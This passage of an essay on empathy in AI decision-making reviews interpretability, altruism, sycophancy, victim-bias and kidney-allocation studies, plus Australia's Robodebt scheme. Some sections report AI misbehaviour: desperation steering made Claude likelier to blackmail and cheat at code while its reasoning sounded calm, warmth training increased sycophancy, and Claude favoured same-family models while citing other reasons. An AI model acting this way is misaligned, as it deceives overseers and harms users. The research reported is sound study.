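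If the vectors do more than register emotions, changing them should change what the model chooses. Sofroniew and colleagues paired 64 activities in every combination and asked Claude which of the two it would prefer, presenting each pair in both orders, for a total of 4,032 questions. They converted the answers into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2465, formatting data into tables 1374, and helping someone defraud elderly people of their savings 583. The model tended to prefer activities that made the "blissful" vector more active (a correlation of 0.71) and to avoid those that activated the "hostile" vector (−0.74).

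The researchers then steered the model by strengthening one vector while it read half of the activities. Strengthening the "blissful" vector raised the ratings of those activities by 212 points on average, and strengthening the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, if Claude had chosen an activity over some alternative half the time, it would choose it about 77 per cent of the time after the first change and 15 per cent after the second. Across 35 vectors, those that correlated more strongly with Claude's preferences also changed them more. In tests of misconduct, steering towards desperation made the model more likely to blackmail someone or cheat at programming, and steering towards calm made both less likely.

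These experiments show that the vectors influence choices, but not that they make people's welfare count for more. The researchers made activities more attractive to the model by applying the "blissful" vector to them, whether or not the activities were good for anyone. The official would make the same kind of mistake if a sunny morning made her approve whichever claim was on her desk. To do empathy's work of weighing, a pattern would have to be active because of somebody's need and make the model give that need more weight.

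### The features behind generous allocations

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, studied a choice that does involve somebody else's interests. In the Dictator Game, a player receives 100 units of money and decides how much to give to an anonymous recipient. The researchers told Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model that anyone can download and inspect, that it was either a "generous" or a "selfish" decision maker, and kept every other word the same. It gave away 49.1 per cent of the money when called generous and 22.1 per cent when called selfish. Without either word it gave 46.4 per cent, whereas people in such experiments give about 28 per cent.

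They then used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations down into many simpler components called features, and selected the 2,048 features that differed most consistently between the generous and selfish versions. Some were more active in multi-step reasoning tasks, and others in tasks that involve quick associations, such as judging whether a film review is positive.

The researchers tested which features mattered by running the generous version of the game with some features' values replaced by those from the selfish version. Replacing the features linked to reasoning lowered giving by 10.3 percentage points, compared with 1.0 point for those linked to quick associations and 0.6 for a random set of the other features.

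Zhang and colleagues also sorted the features by the words each made more likely. Features that promoted words such as "equal", "split" or "zero" substantially affected how much the model gave, while those that promoted words such as "sad", "hate" or "fun" had little effect.

Finally, they steered the model when its instructions didn't assign it a character:

new activations = old activations + α × (generous − selfish)

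The term in brackets is the difference between the two versions in the selected features, and α sets the strength and direction of the steering. The same steering worked in other games. In one, an investor decides how much money to entrust to another player. The model invested 16.4 per cent of its money without steering, 43.2 with α at 1, and 2.8 with α at −1. Steering made almost no difference to its answers to three arithmetic puzzles, so the steering wasn't just making the model produce larger numbers.

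If the labels are right, this model shared money by something closer to a rule about equal division than to an emotional response, which would fit the views of rationalists such as Nagel. But the recipient had no name, story or need, so the game couldn't have tested whether the model responds to need. The word "generous" also barely changed how much the model gave, while "selfish" cut the amount by more than half. The features may therefore explain more about how the model plays a selfish character than about why it usually shares. The researchers suggest that negative feelings such as guilt may be involved, because most of the emotion-related features were negative, but those features had little effect on giving, which is hard to reconcile with this explanation.

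### Whether models act on another's distress

Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026), in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, tested whether AI models help other AI models, sometimes when helping would hurt their own work. Nobody knows whether an AI model has any welfare to protect, but the results are still relevant because the models being tested had to respond to an appeal that read much like a person's.

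In one test, Claude Opus 4.8 had to choose between finishing its own task and dropping it to help another model stuck on a math proof. The researchers wrote five versions of the other model's message, ranging from no distress to extreme distress. Claude stayed with its own task when the distress was absent, mild or moderate. It nearly always helped when the message described hours without progress and a sense of failure.

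However, Claude was responding to *expressed* distress, and its response was closer to all-or-nothing than proportional. If it treated claimants the same way, the man who apologised three times might get its full attention, while someone who described worse hardship in two flat lines might get none. This experiment can't show whether models treat people this way when choosing between them.

In another test, Claude took more account of competing needs. It monitored conversations between AI agents and could intervene when one was abusive, but intervening meant other conversations would go unchecked. It always intervened when fewer than three others would go unchecked, and did so less often as that number rose towards 200. This held for only three of the six conversations tested, but in those three Claude was weighing one case against many, which Bloom thinks empathy does badly.

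The experiments also showed that comforting another model and helping it did not always go together. Grok 4.3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, almost never comforted another model, but it was the most likely to give up its own place in a queue for computing time. Claude was the most likely to comfort a model that had received abusive comments on its work. But when the models could also file a complaint about the reviewer, no model did so in more than a tenth of its trials. An office that chose a system for its sympathetic tone could therefore get one that comforted claimants but didn't file their complaints.

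Two of the five models, Claude and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, favoured models from their own family. For Claude, the label mattered more than the model behind it. In a resource-sharing test, Claude shared in 51 per cent of cases when its partner was OpenAI's GPT-5.5 labelled as Claude, but in only 15 per cent when its partner was another copy of Claude labelled as GPT-5.5. It usually said that it shared for efficiency or refused so it could focus on its own task, without mentioning which model it was dealing with.

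Claude's bias is evidence that a machine can favour its own group whether or not it has anything like the football fans' feeling for their side. This counts against the argument that a machine without feelings would be impartial. The bias could also affect people. Cassel and colleagues give the example of a lender's AI agent that offers worse terms to customers whose own agents come from another company.

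The researchers work at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, and Claude came first overall, showing apparent regard for other models in 38 per cent of cases, compared with 27 to 32 per cent for the rest. They acknowledge that the behaviour might come from imitating human manners or from a general aversion to distressed language, rather than from consideration of the other model's welfare.

### What happens when developers train for warmth

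Developers often want a model to sound as if it cares. Amanda Askell, the philosopher who leads Anthropic's work on Claude's personality, said in Observer's *Anthropic Philosopher Amanda Askell Says Claude May Replace Her Job One Day* (2026) that models should ideally become very good at empathy "in hopefully the right way". But a model's tone is poor evidence of what is happening inside it. In some of Anthropic's experiments, strengthening the "desperate" vector made Claude cheat more while its written reasoning stayed calm and methodical.

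Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested how training a model to be warm changes its answers. They collected real conversations between people and language models and rewrote the models' replies to sound warmer without changing their content. They then trained five models on the rewritten replies and tested each model before and after training with questions about medicine, general knowledge, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

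The warm models made more mistakes on all four kinds of question. Their error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher on average, and 8.6 points higher on the medical questions. (The study's summary gives a range of 10 to 30 points, well above these averages.) When the user also expressed sadness, the average gap between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points.

The training also increased sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when the users are wrong. When a user added a mistaken belief to the question, such as that London is the capital of France, the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the originals'.

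The researchers checked whether retraining had simply damaged the models. Most of the warm models did as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. The researchers also trained three of the original models the same way on replies rewritten to sound cold, and the resulting error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. Telling a model to be warm, without retraining it, had similar but weaker and less consistent effects.

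This is good evidence that training for a warm manner can make a model less accurate, but not that concern does the same. Ibrahim and colleagues define warmth by whether a reply leads users to infer good intentions. A doctor who was concerned about a sad patient would be more careful to correct a dangerous mistake. In the Anthropic study, the "loving" vector rose before Claude's reply to the man with chest pains, and Claude told him directly that he needed to take them seriously. One reply can't establish a pattern, but it shows that a rise in this vector can precede a frank answer. The five models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained date from 2024, and developers may since have found better ways to combine warmth and accuracy.

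*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) disputes that empathy is to blame for such declines. The study compared four levels of warmth with the general warmth that Ibrahim and colleagues had used. It also tested three sets of instructions that limit warmth. One reserves warmth for emotional matters and asks for directness about facts, one puts accuracy first, and one warns the model against sycophancy. If a model can follow such instructions reliably, a developer need not choose between a kind model and an accurate one. The hard cases would be those where the emotional question is also the factual one, as when a frightened patient asks whether a lump is anything to worry about.

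An accurate and sympathetic reply can still be useless. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026) presents a test for "goal displacement" in models' advice. For example, a claimant who asks how to appeal before Friday might receive four paragraphs about how stressful the situation must be and nothing about the appeal form.

### Feelings that a chatbot should not validate

A related argument against empathetic chatbots is about feelings instead of facts. Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he is furious with his sister because she won't lend him money, and it replies that his anger makes complete sense. The argument runs as follows:

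1. To validate a feeling is to tell someone that it fits the situation.
2. Some feelings don't fit. The sister may have lent him money three times already and never got it back.
3. The chatbot hears only his side, and if its developer has rewarded it for replies that users like, it has a reason to take that side.
4. So it will often confirm feelings that it ought to question, and he may act on them.

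Smith would have agreed with the first two steps, since he thought we can't approve of someone's anger until we know what provoked it.

Friends validate bad feelings too, but the man's friend may know his sister and can ask him about it again next week. A chatbot may also be available at any hour and keep discussing the subject for as long as the user wants. If someone is convinced that his neighbours are plotting against him, a chatbot that agrees with him all night could do real harm.

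The third step is the weakest, because a listener can acknowledge a feeling without endorsing it. The chatbot could say that the man sounds hurt and then ask why his sister refused, roughly as a good counsellor would. Nothing about language models prevents this. Ibrahim and colleagues measured agreement with false statements, not with unjustified anger, so their results support the argument only by analogy. But the analogy is close enough to be concerning, especially because the warm models' accuracy fell most when users were sad.

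### Function or imitation

One reading of this evidence is that only function matters for decisions. The official's dread helps the man because it responds to how badly off he is and changes what she does. If a pattern in a model becomes more active as danger grows and makes the model respond to that danger, it serves the same function, whether or not the model feels anything. Anthropic compares Claude to a method actor, whose beliefs about a character's emotions affect how he performs. On this view, a fault such as ignoring moderate distress is an ordinary defect that better training might fix.

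Alternatively, the model may have copied what people write about caring, and the copy may fail where the writing gives no guidance. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, as UA.News reports, thinks models are more likely to be reproducing how people describe and react to pain than feeling any. Anthropic traces the emotion vectors mainly to the stage of training in which the model learns to predict human text, which supports part of this view. Ibrahim and colleagues expected their warm models to make more mistakes for a similar reason. People who want to seem warm often soften the truth or tell white lies, so a model that learns warmth from their writing may learn to do the same.

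The Tylenol test can't distinguish between these readings, because people have written a great deal about Tylenol overdoses. *Does Claude care about others the same way humans do?* asks whether the care an AI system has learned to express would still guide its actions if it became far more powerful and nobody could stop it. No human writer has been in that position. Damasio and his colleagues would want such a system to have something of its own to lose, but a system could have that and still not care about anyone else.

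Those who think function is enough can reply that human empathy also developed in different circumstances, among small groups of people who knew each other. It works poorly for three million strangers, yet nobody concludes that human concern is only an imitation. This is a fair reply, but a person who is concerned about someone's welfare can use that aim to work out what to do in a new situation, and a model that has learned only what kind people tend to write has no such aim.

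A model that imitated kindness would differ from one that aimed at a person's welfare in cases where the kind-sounding answer is wrong. Suppose a man is behind on his rent, and the government changes the rules so that an emergency payment counts as income and ends his help with rent. Most of what was written before the change would suggest offering him the payment. The first model might offer it, while the second would check whether taking it would leave him worse off.

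## How AI systems decide who gets help

If a benefits official asked a language model to rank claimants, it might put a man who wrote a moving letter first, because it may have learned from human writing whom people tend to favour. Researchers have tested many models on such choices, though almost all of the choices were hypothetical.

### Sixteen models and one hungry child

Raiyan ran the largest test of whether language models show the identifiable victim effect, which in people is probably small and may not exist. In March and April 2026, Raiyan put 16 models from nine companies through ten experiments and collected 51,955 usable answers. In the basic experiment, which followed the one by Small and colleagues, the model read about either a single child, such as Rokia, or millions of hungry people, and chose how much of $5 to donate, in whole dollars. It also rated how upset and sympathetic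 it felt.

On average, the models gave $4.06 to the single child and $3.79 to the many victims (d = 0.22), an effect about twice the 0.10 that Lee and Feeley estimated for people. But the models differed widely. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 gave the child $4.36 and the many $3.18 (d = 1.56). OpenAI's GPT-5.2 gave the child less than the many, $3.27 against $3.95 (d = −0.85), and so did DeepSeek-R1 (d = −0.43). Raiyan describes this reversal as typical of models specialised for reasoning. However, R1 is the only one of the 16 models that the study classifies as a reasoning model, so GPT-5.2's result is weak evidence about reasoning in general.

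Post-training may strengthen the effect. The version of Meta's Llama 3 70B without post-training had an effect of 0.47, while the post-trained version had an effect of 1.38 because it gave the child the full $5 every time. Perhaps the people who rate answers during post-training prefer those that respond warmly to a personal story. Raiyan cautions that the two versions may differ in other ways too. Results from the smaller Llama model don't support this explanation, since its post-trained version gave everyone $5 and its other version often failed to answer in a usable form.

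The models were also poor at taking the number of victims into account. They gave $3.29 on average when one child was hungry and $2.38 when three million were. When a prompt described every victim in detail, eight sick children received the same as one, about $3.59. In another experiment, the models could divide their $5 between Rokia and a general fund for the food crisis. They gave her $2.47 and the fund $1.28.

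These results add to the evidence against the argument that a machine without feelings will be impartial. Many of the models favour a vividly described child even if they feel nothing, and if they have something that functions as feeling, the argument doesn't apply to them. The variation between models also counts against the argument. Kimi K2.5 strongly favoured the child and GPT-5.2 strongly favoured the crowd, though nobody has shown that Kimi K2.5 feels more. A benefits office therefore can't tell from a model's presumed lack of feeling how biased it will be, or in which direction.

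### Reasoning can make the bias worse

In the experiments by Small and colleagues, people who did arithmetic gave less to Rokia than people who described their feelings. Raiyan found the same in models, which gave an identified child $2.84 after arithmetic problems and $3.35 after questions about feelings. Asking models to reason about the donation itself had a more surprising effect:

| Instruction before donating | To one child | To many victims | d |
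|---|---|---|---|
| None | $3.00 | $2.83 | 0.15 |
| Think step by step | $3.26 | $2.84 | 0.41 |
| Think about the victims' feelings | $3.51 | $3.22 | 0.28 |
| Think about lives saved per dollar | $3.15 | $3.23 | −0.05 |

The ordinary step-by-step instruction nearly tripled the bias, even though it told the model to consider how many people it could help and how to use the money most effectively. Only the last instruction, which asked for explicitly utilitarian reasoning about cost-effectiveness and total welfare, reliably removed the bias. Raiyan suggests that when a model writes out its thoughts, each sympathetic sentence makes the next one more sympathetic. This is plausible, but Raiyan did not analyse the written reasoning to check.

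The utilitarian instruction worked because it raised donations to the many victims by 40 cents, while donations to the child also rose slightly. So a model can become more even-handed without becoming less generous, unlike the donors in the experiments by Small and colleagues.

Telling a model about the identifiable victim effect doesn't remove it. Models could almost always describe the effect when Raiyan asked. But when they read a short lesson about it before donating, they gave the identified child as much as before and cut donations to the many victims by 18 cents. A similar lesson for people had instead mainly cut their donations to Rokia. Even models told that such favouritism was irrational, and that they should try to be consistent, still favoured the child (d = 0.27).

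### How much weight the donation experiments can bear

Raiyan's study is a preprint by a single author, and the money was imaginary. A model can't spend $5, so it loses nothing by giving it away. Two models gave the maximum to everyone, so the experiment could not have detected a preference in them. Several others reached the maximum for the child.

The wording of the prompts may matter more. In nine of the ten experiments, the prompt told every model that it was a participant in a behavioural economics study and should "answer naturally and honestly as a person would". Rokia's story is famous in psychology, so a model following this instruction might have reproduced what its training data contained about human participants. An office using a model to rank claims would have no reason to ask it to act like a study participant.

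The results also depend on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses each word. At zero, GPT-5.2 favoured the identified child (d = 0.44), but at 0.7 it strongly favoured the many (d = −1.57). OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B switched in the opposite direction, from −0.39 to 2.64. Across all models, the effect was 0.24 at zero and 0.10 at 0.7. Since about three quarters of the trials used the higher setting, the headline figure of 0.22 may be too high, and the average model may be no more biased than the average person. There is better evidence that some models are heavily biased.

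### Two patients and one kidney

Choosing between patients is closer to the official's problem than donating $5 is, because one person's gain is another's loss. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues asked language models to choose between two imaginary patients who needed the same kidney, and compared the models' choices with people's choices in earlier experiments. Most of the models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-R1, are now old.

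When two patients differed in only one respect, the models mostly made the same choice as people, picking the younger patient or the lighter drinker. They matched people less reliably on the number of dependants. Most people favoured the patient with more, but Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured the one with fewer.

Larger differences appeared when the models had to weigh several traits at once. The patients Dickerson and colleagues described were 30 or 70 years old, drank once a month or five times a day, and were either healthy apart from their kidneys or in remission from skin cancer. People usually cared most about age, but would choose a healthy 70-year-old who rarely drank over a 30-year-old who drank heavily and had had cancer. The two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, while Llama 3.3 always chose the lighter drinker.

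A simple scoring rule shows the difference. Suppose that being young is worth 3 points, drinking rarely 2 points, and having no other illness 2 points:

- A young, healthy heavy drinker scores 3 + 2 = 5 and beats an old, healthy light drinker, who scores 2 + 2 = 4.
- A young heavy drinker who has had cancer scores only 3, and loses to the same old patient.

These invented weights reproduce the pattern in people's choices. To reproduce DeepSeek's choices, youth would have to be worth more than 4 points, so that no combination of the other traits could outweigh it. A decision-maker like this ignores facts that affect how much good the kidney would do, though it isn't necessarily unsympathetic.

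The models were also more decisive than people. When Dickerson and colleagues added the option of flipping a coin, people used it in many kinds of cases, but most models hardly ever did. Changing the option to "I need more information" made little difference. Without the coin option, 17 per cent of people's answers went against the majority, compared with between 0.2 and 6 per cent of each model's answers.

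This last comparison is between many people and one model that answered many times. A single surgeon might also give the same answer every time. Dickerson and colleagues reply that hospitals would also ask the same model repeatedly. That is a good reason to study the model's consistency, but not to consider it a fault, since patients with the same needs should normally get the same answer. The danger is that a model used in a hundred hospitals would repeat the same mistake in all of them, whereas a hundred surgeons would disagree and somebody might notice the mistake.

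A model's lack of hesitation is harder to defend. If two patients have equally strong claims, always picking the lighter drinker gives the other patient no chance, when a coin flip would give them both an equal one. But people may flip coins for reasons that have little to do with fairness. In Fetzer's *Who gets the kidney?* (2026), an article from Penn State University, Hosseini suggests that people may do it because they don't want to be responsible for the choice.

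Dickerson and colleagues then trained four smaller models on 3,960 decisions by 132 people. The best of them predicted people's choices correctly 58 per cent of the time before this training and 77 per cent afterwards, about as well as a simple decision tree fitted to the same data. The trained models also learned roughly how often people flip a coin, but they mostly did so in the wrong cases. More than 60 per cent of their coin flips came where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than three quarters of the cases where the person had flipped a coin.

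### Victims, inaction and everyday advice

Sympathy can also affect how people judge a victim's character. In *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, Liu (2026) asked five models to rate a student called Lucia, who lends a classmate her iPad. The classmate returns it in one version and breaks it in the other. Lucia does the same thing in both, but people in an earlier experiment had rated victims about half a point more moral on a nine-point scale. The models rated Lucia higher when the iPad was broken, by between 0.5 points (DeepSeek V3.1) and 1.9 points (Gemini 2.5 Flash).

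People had thought less of the victim in a story about sexual assault when she first consented and then asked the man to stop. Liu reports that no model penalised her for this, but only two models rated both versions of the story, and both gave her the maximum score each time. The study also used only about ten answers for each version of a story, so it is weak evidence that the models improve on human judgement. It does show that a model can be erratic, since Gemini 2.5 Flash's awards in a workplace discrimination case ranged from $20 million to $325 million.

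Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) found a different weakness in the models they tested. In *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, they compared models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 realistic dilemmas. The models gave more altruistic answers than people did when self-interest conflicted with the common good. But when the choice was whether to break a moral rule for a better outcome, the models showed a stronger omission bias than people, which is a preference for doing nothing over acting. Most of the models also tended to answer "no" however the question was worded, which people did not.

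A bias of this kind could matter a great deal in a benefits office. A model that leans towards "no" would keep a man's payments going if asked whether to stop them, but might end them if asked whether to continue them. Both answers would depend on the wording of the question, not on his needs. More sympathy would not obviously help, since the models already gave unusually altruistic answers to some of the dilemmas.

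People also ask models for advice about their own lives, and the advice can affect others. Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Growth First, Care Second?*, took 5,728 dilemmas from Reddit forums about careers, friendship and relationships, and asked three models to choose between the two options in each. GPT-4o labelled the main value behind every option, and the researchers grouped the 2,288 resulting labels under four headings: exploration and growth, security and stability, achievement and impact, and benevolence and connection. They then calculated how often each value won:

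R = (R₁ + R₂ + R₃) ÷ 3

Each term in brackets is the share of dilemmas in which the model chose that value over one of the other three. A value chosen as often as it was rejected would score 0.5. In all three models, benevolence and connection scored significantly lower than each of the other values.

This result can't establish that models undervalue care. The study did not ask people to choose between the same options, so we don't know whether human advisers would have chosen differently. The heading also covers a wide range of values. One is "Perseverance in Love", but a caring friend might well advise someone in a miserable relationship to leave. The labels are uncertain too, because each option received only one label, from one of the three models being tested.

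In all such studies, the way a prompt is presented may also affect the model's answers. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that models could change their moral judgements when the researchers merely renamed "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". They argue that this invalidates earlier conclusions about models' moral judgements. Later researchers have taken precautions, such as Raiyan's use of three wordings for each prompt. When Chen and colleagues reversed the order of the options, 92.5 per cent of the choices stayed the same. This suggests that the overall pattern is reliable, but the other 7.5 per cent of choices changed, so the order of the options could still affect whether a particular claimant gets help.

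### How Robodebt produced false debts

Governments used much simpler systems to make welfare decisions long before language models. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, tried to recover suspected overpayments from people on benefits. According to The Daily Aus' *‘Crude and cruel’*, the system compared the income people reported each fortnight with the annual income on their tax records. If the comparison suggested an overpayment, the system issued a debt notice without anyone checking it.

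The mistake was to spread a year's income evenly over the year, a method called income averaging. Suppose a woman is out of work for the first 13 fortnights of the year and correctly reports that she has earned nothing. She then finds a job and earns $26,000 in the remaining 13, so she stops claiming. Suppose too that the benefit is $500 a fortnight, and falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above $100. (These rates are invented.) The calculation would go like this:

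1. Average income: $26,000 ÷ 26 = $1,000 a fortnight.
2. Reduction in benefit at that income: ($1,000 − $100) × 0.5 = $450 a fortnight.
3. Apparent debt for the 13 fortnights on benefit: $450 × 13 = $5,850.

She owes nothing, because she had no income while she was claiming. Averaging annual income gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount all year, but many people on benefits don't. Peter Whiteford, who analysed the method for the official inquiry, points out in The Conversation that averaging was particularly unsuitable for students, because the academic year and the tax year start at different times.

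Mortgage Business reports that the scheme raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people between July 2015 and November 2019. Not everyone paid, but according to The New Daily (2023), the government wrongly recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people. The government settled with victims for $1.2 billion in 2020, and in September 2025 it agreed to pay a further $475 million in compensation, subject to court approval.

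The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which the government set up in 2022, concluded that the scheme's use of averaging was inaccurate and unlawful. Its final report, quoted in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" and said it had made many people feel like criminals. The witnesses included mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

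### Whether empathy would have prevented it

Robodebt wrongly calculated that the woman owed money because it averaged her income. A program that used her actual fortnightly earnings would have correctly found that she owed nothing, without having any more empathy, so the case does not prove that machines without empathy harm people. A kind official would have reached the same wrong sum if a manager had told her to average everyone's income. The official might have telephoned before sending the notice and learned about the months without work, but the office could also have made that check compulsory, whether or not its staff felt empathy.

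The scheme broke the law, so bad law doesn't explain the harm either. According to The New Daily, the inquiry heard that officials had ignored serious questions and advice about whether the scheme was legal. If they had acted on that advice, they could have stopped the false debts, whatever they felt about the people billed.

Appeals didn't stop the scheme. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that tribunals had repeatedly ruled against income averaging. An appeal could cancel one person's debt, but nothing forced the government to apply the ruling to everybody else. *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, APRA, records that the scheme was also facing heavy public criticism by the end of 2016. The government kept using averaging until November 2019.

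The false debts therefore came from a bad method that officials used unlawfully, and they continued for years because the government did not act on the appeals that people won. The program's own lack of empathy explains very little of this, but empathy may still have mattered among the people in charge. The Royal Commission's report discusses different mindsets towards welfare, including one that recognises that many citizens will need income support at some time in their lives. A minister who thought this way might have taken the complaints more seriously. But the evidence doesn't show whether the people in charge felt too little for the victims or felt for them and carried on anyway.

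Robodebt was consistent but unfair, because it applied the same formula to everyone and the formula went wrong mainly for people with uneven earnings. But anyone who knew the formula could check its results with a calculator. A language model's preference for younger patients or vivid stories is harder to check, because it isn't written down anywhere and may disappear when somebody rewords the question.

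### The comparison that nobody has made

To test whether deciders without empathy make worse decisions about welfare, researchers would need to compare deciders that differ only in empathy and measure how the people affected fared. None of these studies does this. The experiments with language models recorded choices about imaginary people, so they had no effects on welfare to measure. Robodebt had real victims, but no scheme with the same rules and a more empathic decider ran alongside it for comparison.

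A proper trial might randomly assign real claimants to one of two versions of a system. Both versions would have the same information, budget, legal rules and appeals, but only one would have whatever the researchers counted as empathy. A year later, the researchers would compare the claimants' debts, health and housing. The hardest part would be keeping everything else the same. Ibrahim and colleagues found that training models to sound warm also made them less accurate, so if claimants did worse with a warm model, the cause might be its mistakes. Comparing human officials would be difficult for a similar reason, because those with more empathy may also have more experience or lighter caseloads.

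When outcomes haven't been measured, researchers often compare a model's choices with those of ordinary people. A disagreement can point to a mistake without proving one. The people in the kidney experiments had no specified medical training, as Fetzer notes. In the more controversial cases, Dickerson and colleagues found that models gave more weight than people did to the years of life a patient would gain, while people gave more weight to obesity and time on the waiting list. If the aim is to maximize years of life, the models may have chosen better. The case for considering waiting time would have to rest on fairness rather than years gained.

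A model can agree with most people and still make a bad decision. If most people favour one vividly described child over a million others, a model that does the same will match public opinion but also show the bias that Raiyan was looking for. Removing a known bias isn't enough either, because a model might treat the child and the million equally and still give too little to all of them. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) write in the title of a paper that models with less cognitive bias "are not necessarily better decision makers".

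Most people would have chosen the patient with more dependants, but Claude 3.5 Haiku preferred the one with fewer. This preference was a problem because of its effect on the dependants, not because it differed from the majority's. If the patient with more dependants died, several other people would lose someone they relied on, and a decision about welfare should take them into account.

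## Whether a decision can be worse when its outcome is not

Suppose researchers ran the missing trial, and after a year the claimants whose cases went to a machine without empathy had the same debts, health and housing as those whose cases went to a compassionate official. Anyone who judges decisions only by their effect on welfare would have to say the machine and the official decided equally well. Some philosophers would disagree, because they think people can also owe each other loyalty, decisions made for the right reasons, or understanding, and that withholding these things wrongs a person even if he ends up no worse off.

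### Loyalty to particular people

A good deal of partiality looks like a duty, though Bloom treats it mostly as a fault. In *Persons, Character and Morality* (1976), the philosopher Bernard Williams discussed a man who can rescue only one of two people in equal danger, one of whom is his wife. An impartial theory can permit him to save her, perhaps on the principle that everyone does better if spouses look after each other. But Williams thought that a man who had to consult this principle first would have "one thought too many". His wife might hope that the thought of her was enough. He could therefore let her down by consulting the principle, even if he rescued her as quickly as a husband who did not consult it.

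Care ethics makes such relationships the starting point of morality. Nel Noddings, one of its founders, argued in *Caring* (1984) that caring involves two people, one who attends to the other's needs and one who responds to the attention. She concluded that she had no obligation to care for starving children in Africa, because they could not respond to her care unless she abandoned people she already cared for. Many readers found this hard to accept, and in later work Noddings gave more weight to concern for distant people as a basis for justice. In *The Ethics of Care* (2006), Virginia Held objects to moral theories that treat people as independent strangers, since every adult was once a child who would have died without the care of someone partial to them.

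These arguments are convincing about spouses and parents, but they don't transfer easily to a benefits office. The man whose payments stopped can't complain that the official failed to favour him. If he were the official's brother, a well-run office would make her pass his file to a colleague. Held partly agrees. She would give priority to justice and rights in the law and to care in the family, though she wants humane treatment in both. A machine's lack of attachments is therefore not a defect when it serves the public. It would be an advantage if the machine were impartial, but the models that favoured their own family are a reason to check whether it is.

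The question is harder when a system advises one person about her own life. A woman might ask a chatbot whether to leave her job to look after her father. If the chatbot gave her father's welfare no more weight than a stranger's, its advice wouldn't answer her question. But it only has to take her loyalty into account, not share it, just as family solicitors routinely do for clients they aren't fond of.

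### Right actions without right reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, raise two objections to weapons that choose their own targets. One is that nobody can reduce moral judgement to rules for a machine to follow. The other would remain even if engineers solved that problem and the weapon always chose correctly:

1. An act is morally worse in one respect if the agent doesn't do it for the reasons that make it right.
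2. To act for a reason, an agent has to take something as a reason, which requires an attitude such as a belief about what counts in favour of the act.
3. Machines have no such attitudes.
4. So even a machine that always does the right thing never does it for the right reasons, and this counts against letting it make decisions about life and death.

Purves and colleagues support the first step with two imaginary soldiers. One fights in a just war and kills only legitimate targets, but does it because he hates their race. The other is a sociopath who is unaffected by moral reasons. Either might behave exactly as a good soldier would. Armies can't always screen such men out, but most people would be disturbed by a policy of recruiting them on purpose. Purves and colleagues think deploying autonomous weapons would be like adopting that policy.

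They don't conclude that such weapons are always wrong, since the objection could be outweighed, for example if the machines made far fewer mistakes than soldiers do. They also accept the odd consequence that their objection applies to a landmine that can tell soldiers from civilians but not to an ordinary landmine, because only the first selects its targets. The discriminating mine would still be better in another respect, since it would spare civilians. Most people would surely prefer it near their village, which suggests that acting for the right reasons can matter much less than the outcome.

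The philosopher Carissa Véliz reaches a similar view of machines for a different reason in *Moral Zombies* (2021). In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a person but experiences nothing. Véliz argues that algorithms are moral zombies of a sort, because they can do what a moral agent would do without feeling anything. In her view, nobody can understand what it means to hurt someone without having felt pain. An algorithm can hold a list of weighted values, but she argues that a thing that doesn't feel can't value anything, so it can't act for moral reasons.

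This claim is stronger than the claim that a judge must have suffered to judge suffering correctly. Véliz could accept that a machine ranks kidney stones and broken arms correctly from patients' testimony, and still deny that the ranking matters to it. Building a machine that does feel would raise another moral problem. In *A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI* (2016), Jenkins and Purves point out that if artificial agents had moral standing of their own, we would have new worries about creating them to do our bidding.

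John Stuart Mill gave the classic answer to arguments of this kind in *Utilitarianism* (1861), where he wrote that someone who saves a drowning man does the right thing whether he acts from duty or hopes to be paid. The motive affects what we think of the rescuer. The drowning man mostly cares about being rescued, and a claimant who is owed two months of payments may care mostly about having them restored. He could sensibly prefer the scoring program if it restored them on Friday and the compassionate official did so the following Wednesday.

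Motives do matter to the next drowning man, because he may be unable to pay a rescuer who acts for money. An agent that acts for the right reasons is more likely to do well in situations that nobody planned for. This concern is about outcomes, so a developer could in principle address it with better testing, but that would not answer Véliz, who thinks something is missing even from a machine that never makes a mistake.

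Another question is who answers for a mistake. Andreas Matthias and Robert Sparrow have argued that autonomous machines can create a "responsibility gap". If an autonomous weapon kills a civilian by mistake, it may be unfair to blame the commander or the programmer, and it makes no sense to blame the weapon. The gap is easier to close in a public office, where the people who buy a system, set its rules and keep using it after complaints can take responsibility for what it does, and the law can require them to. Véliz's view supports this, because if algorithms can't be accountable, the people behind them have to be.

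Purves and colleagues also mention a "merit gap", which would leave nobody to thank when a machine does something admirable. They find this much less worrying. Their view is hard to reconcile with the idea that acting for the right reasons matters greatly for its own sake, since a machine lacks those reasons whether it rescues or kills people.

### Understanding and mercy

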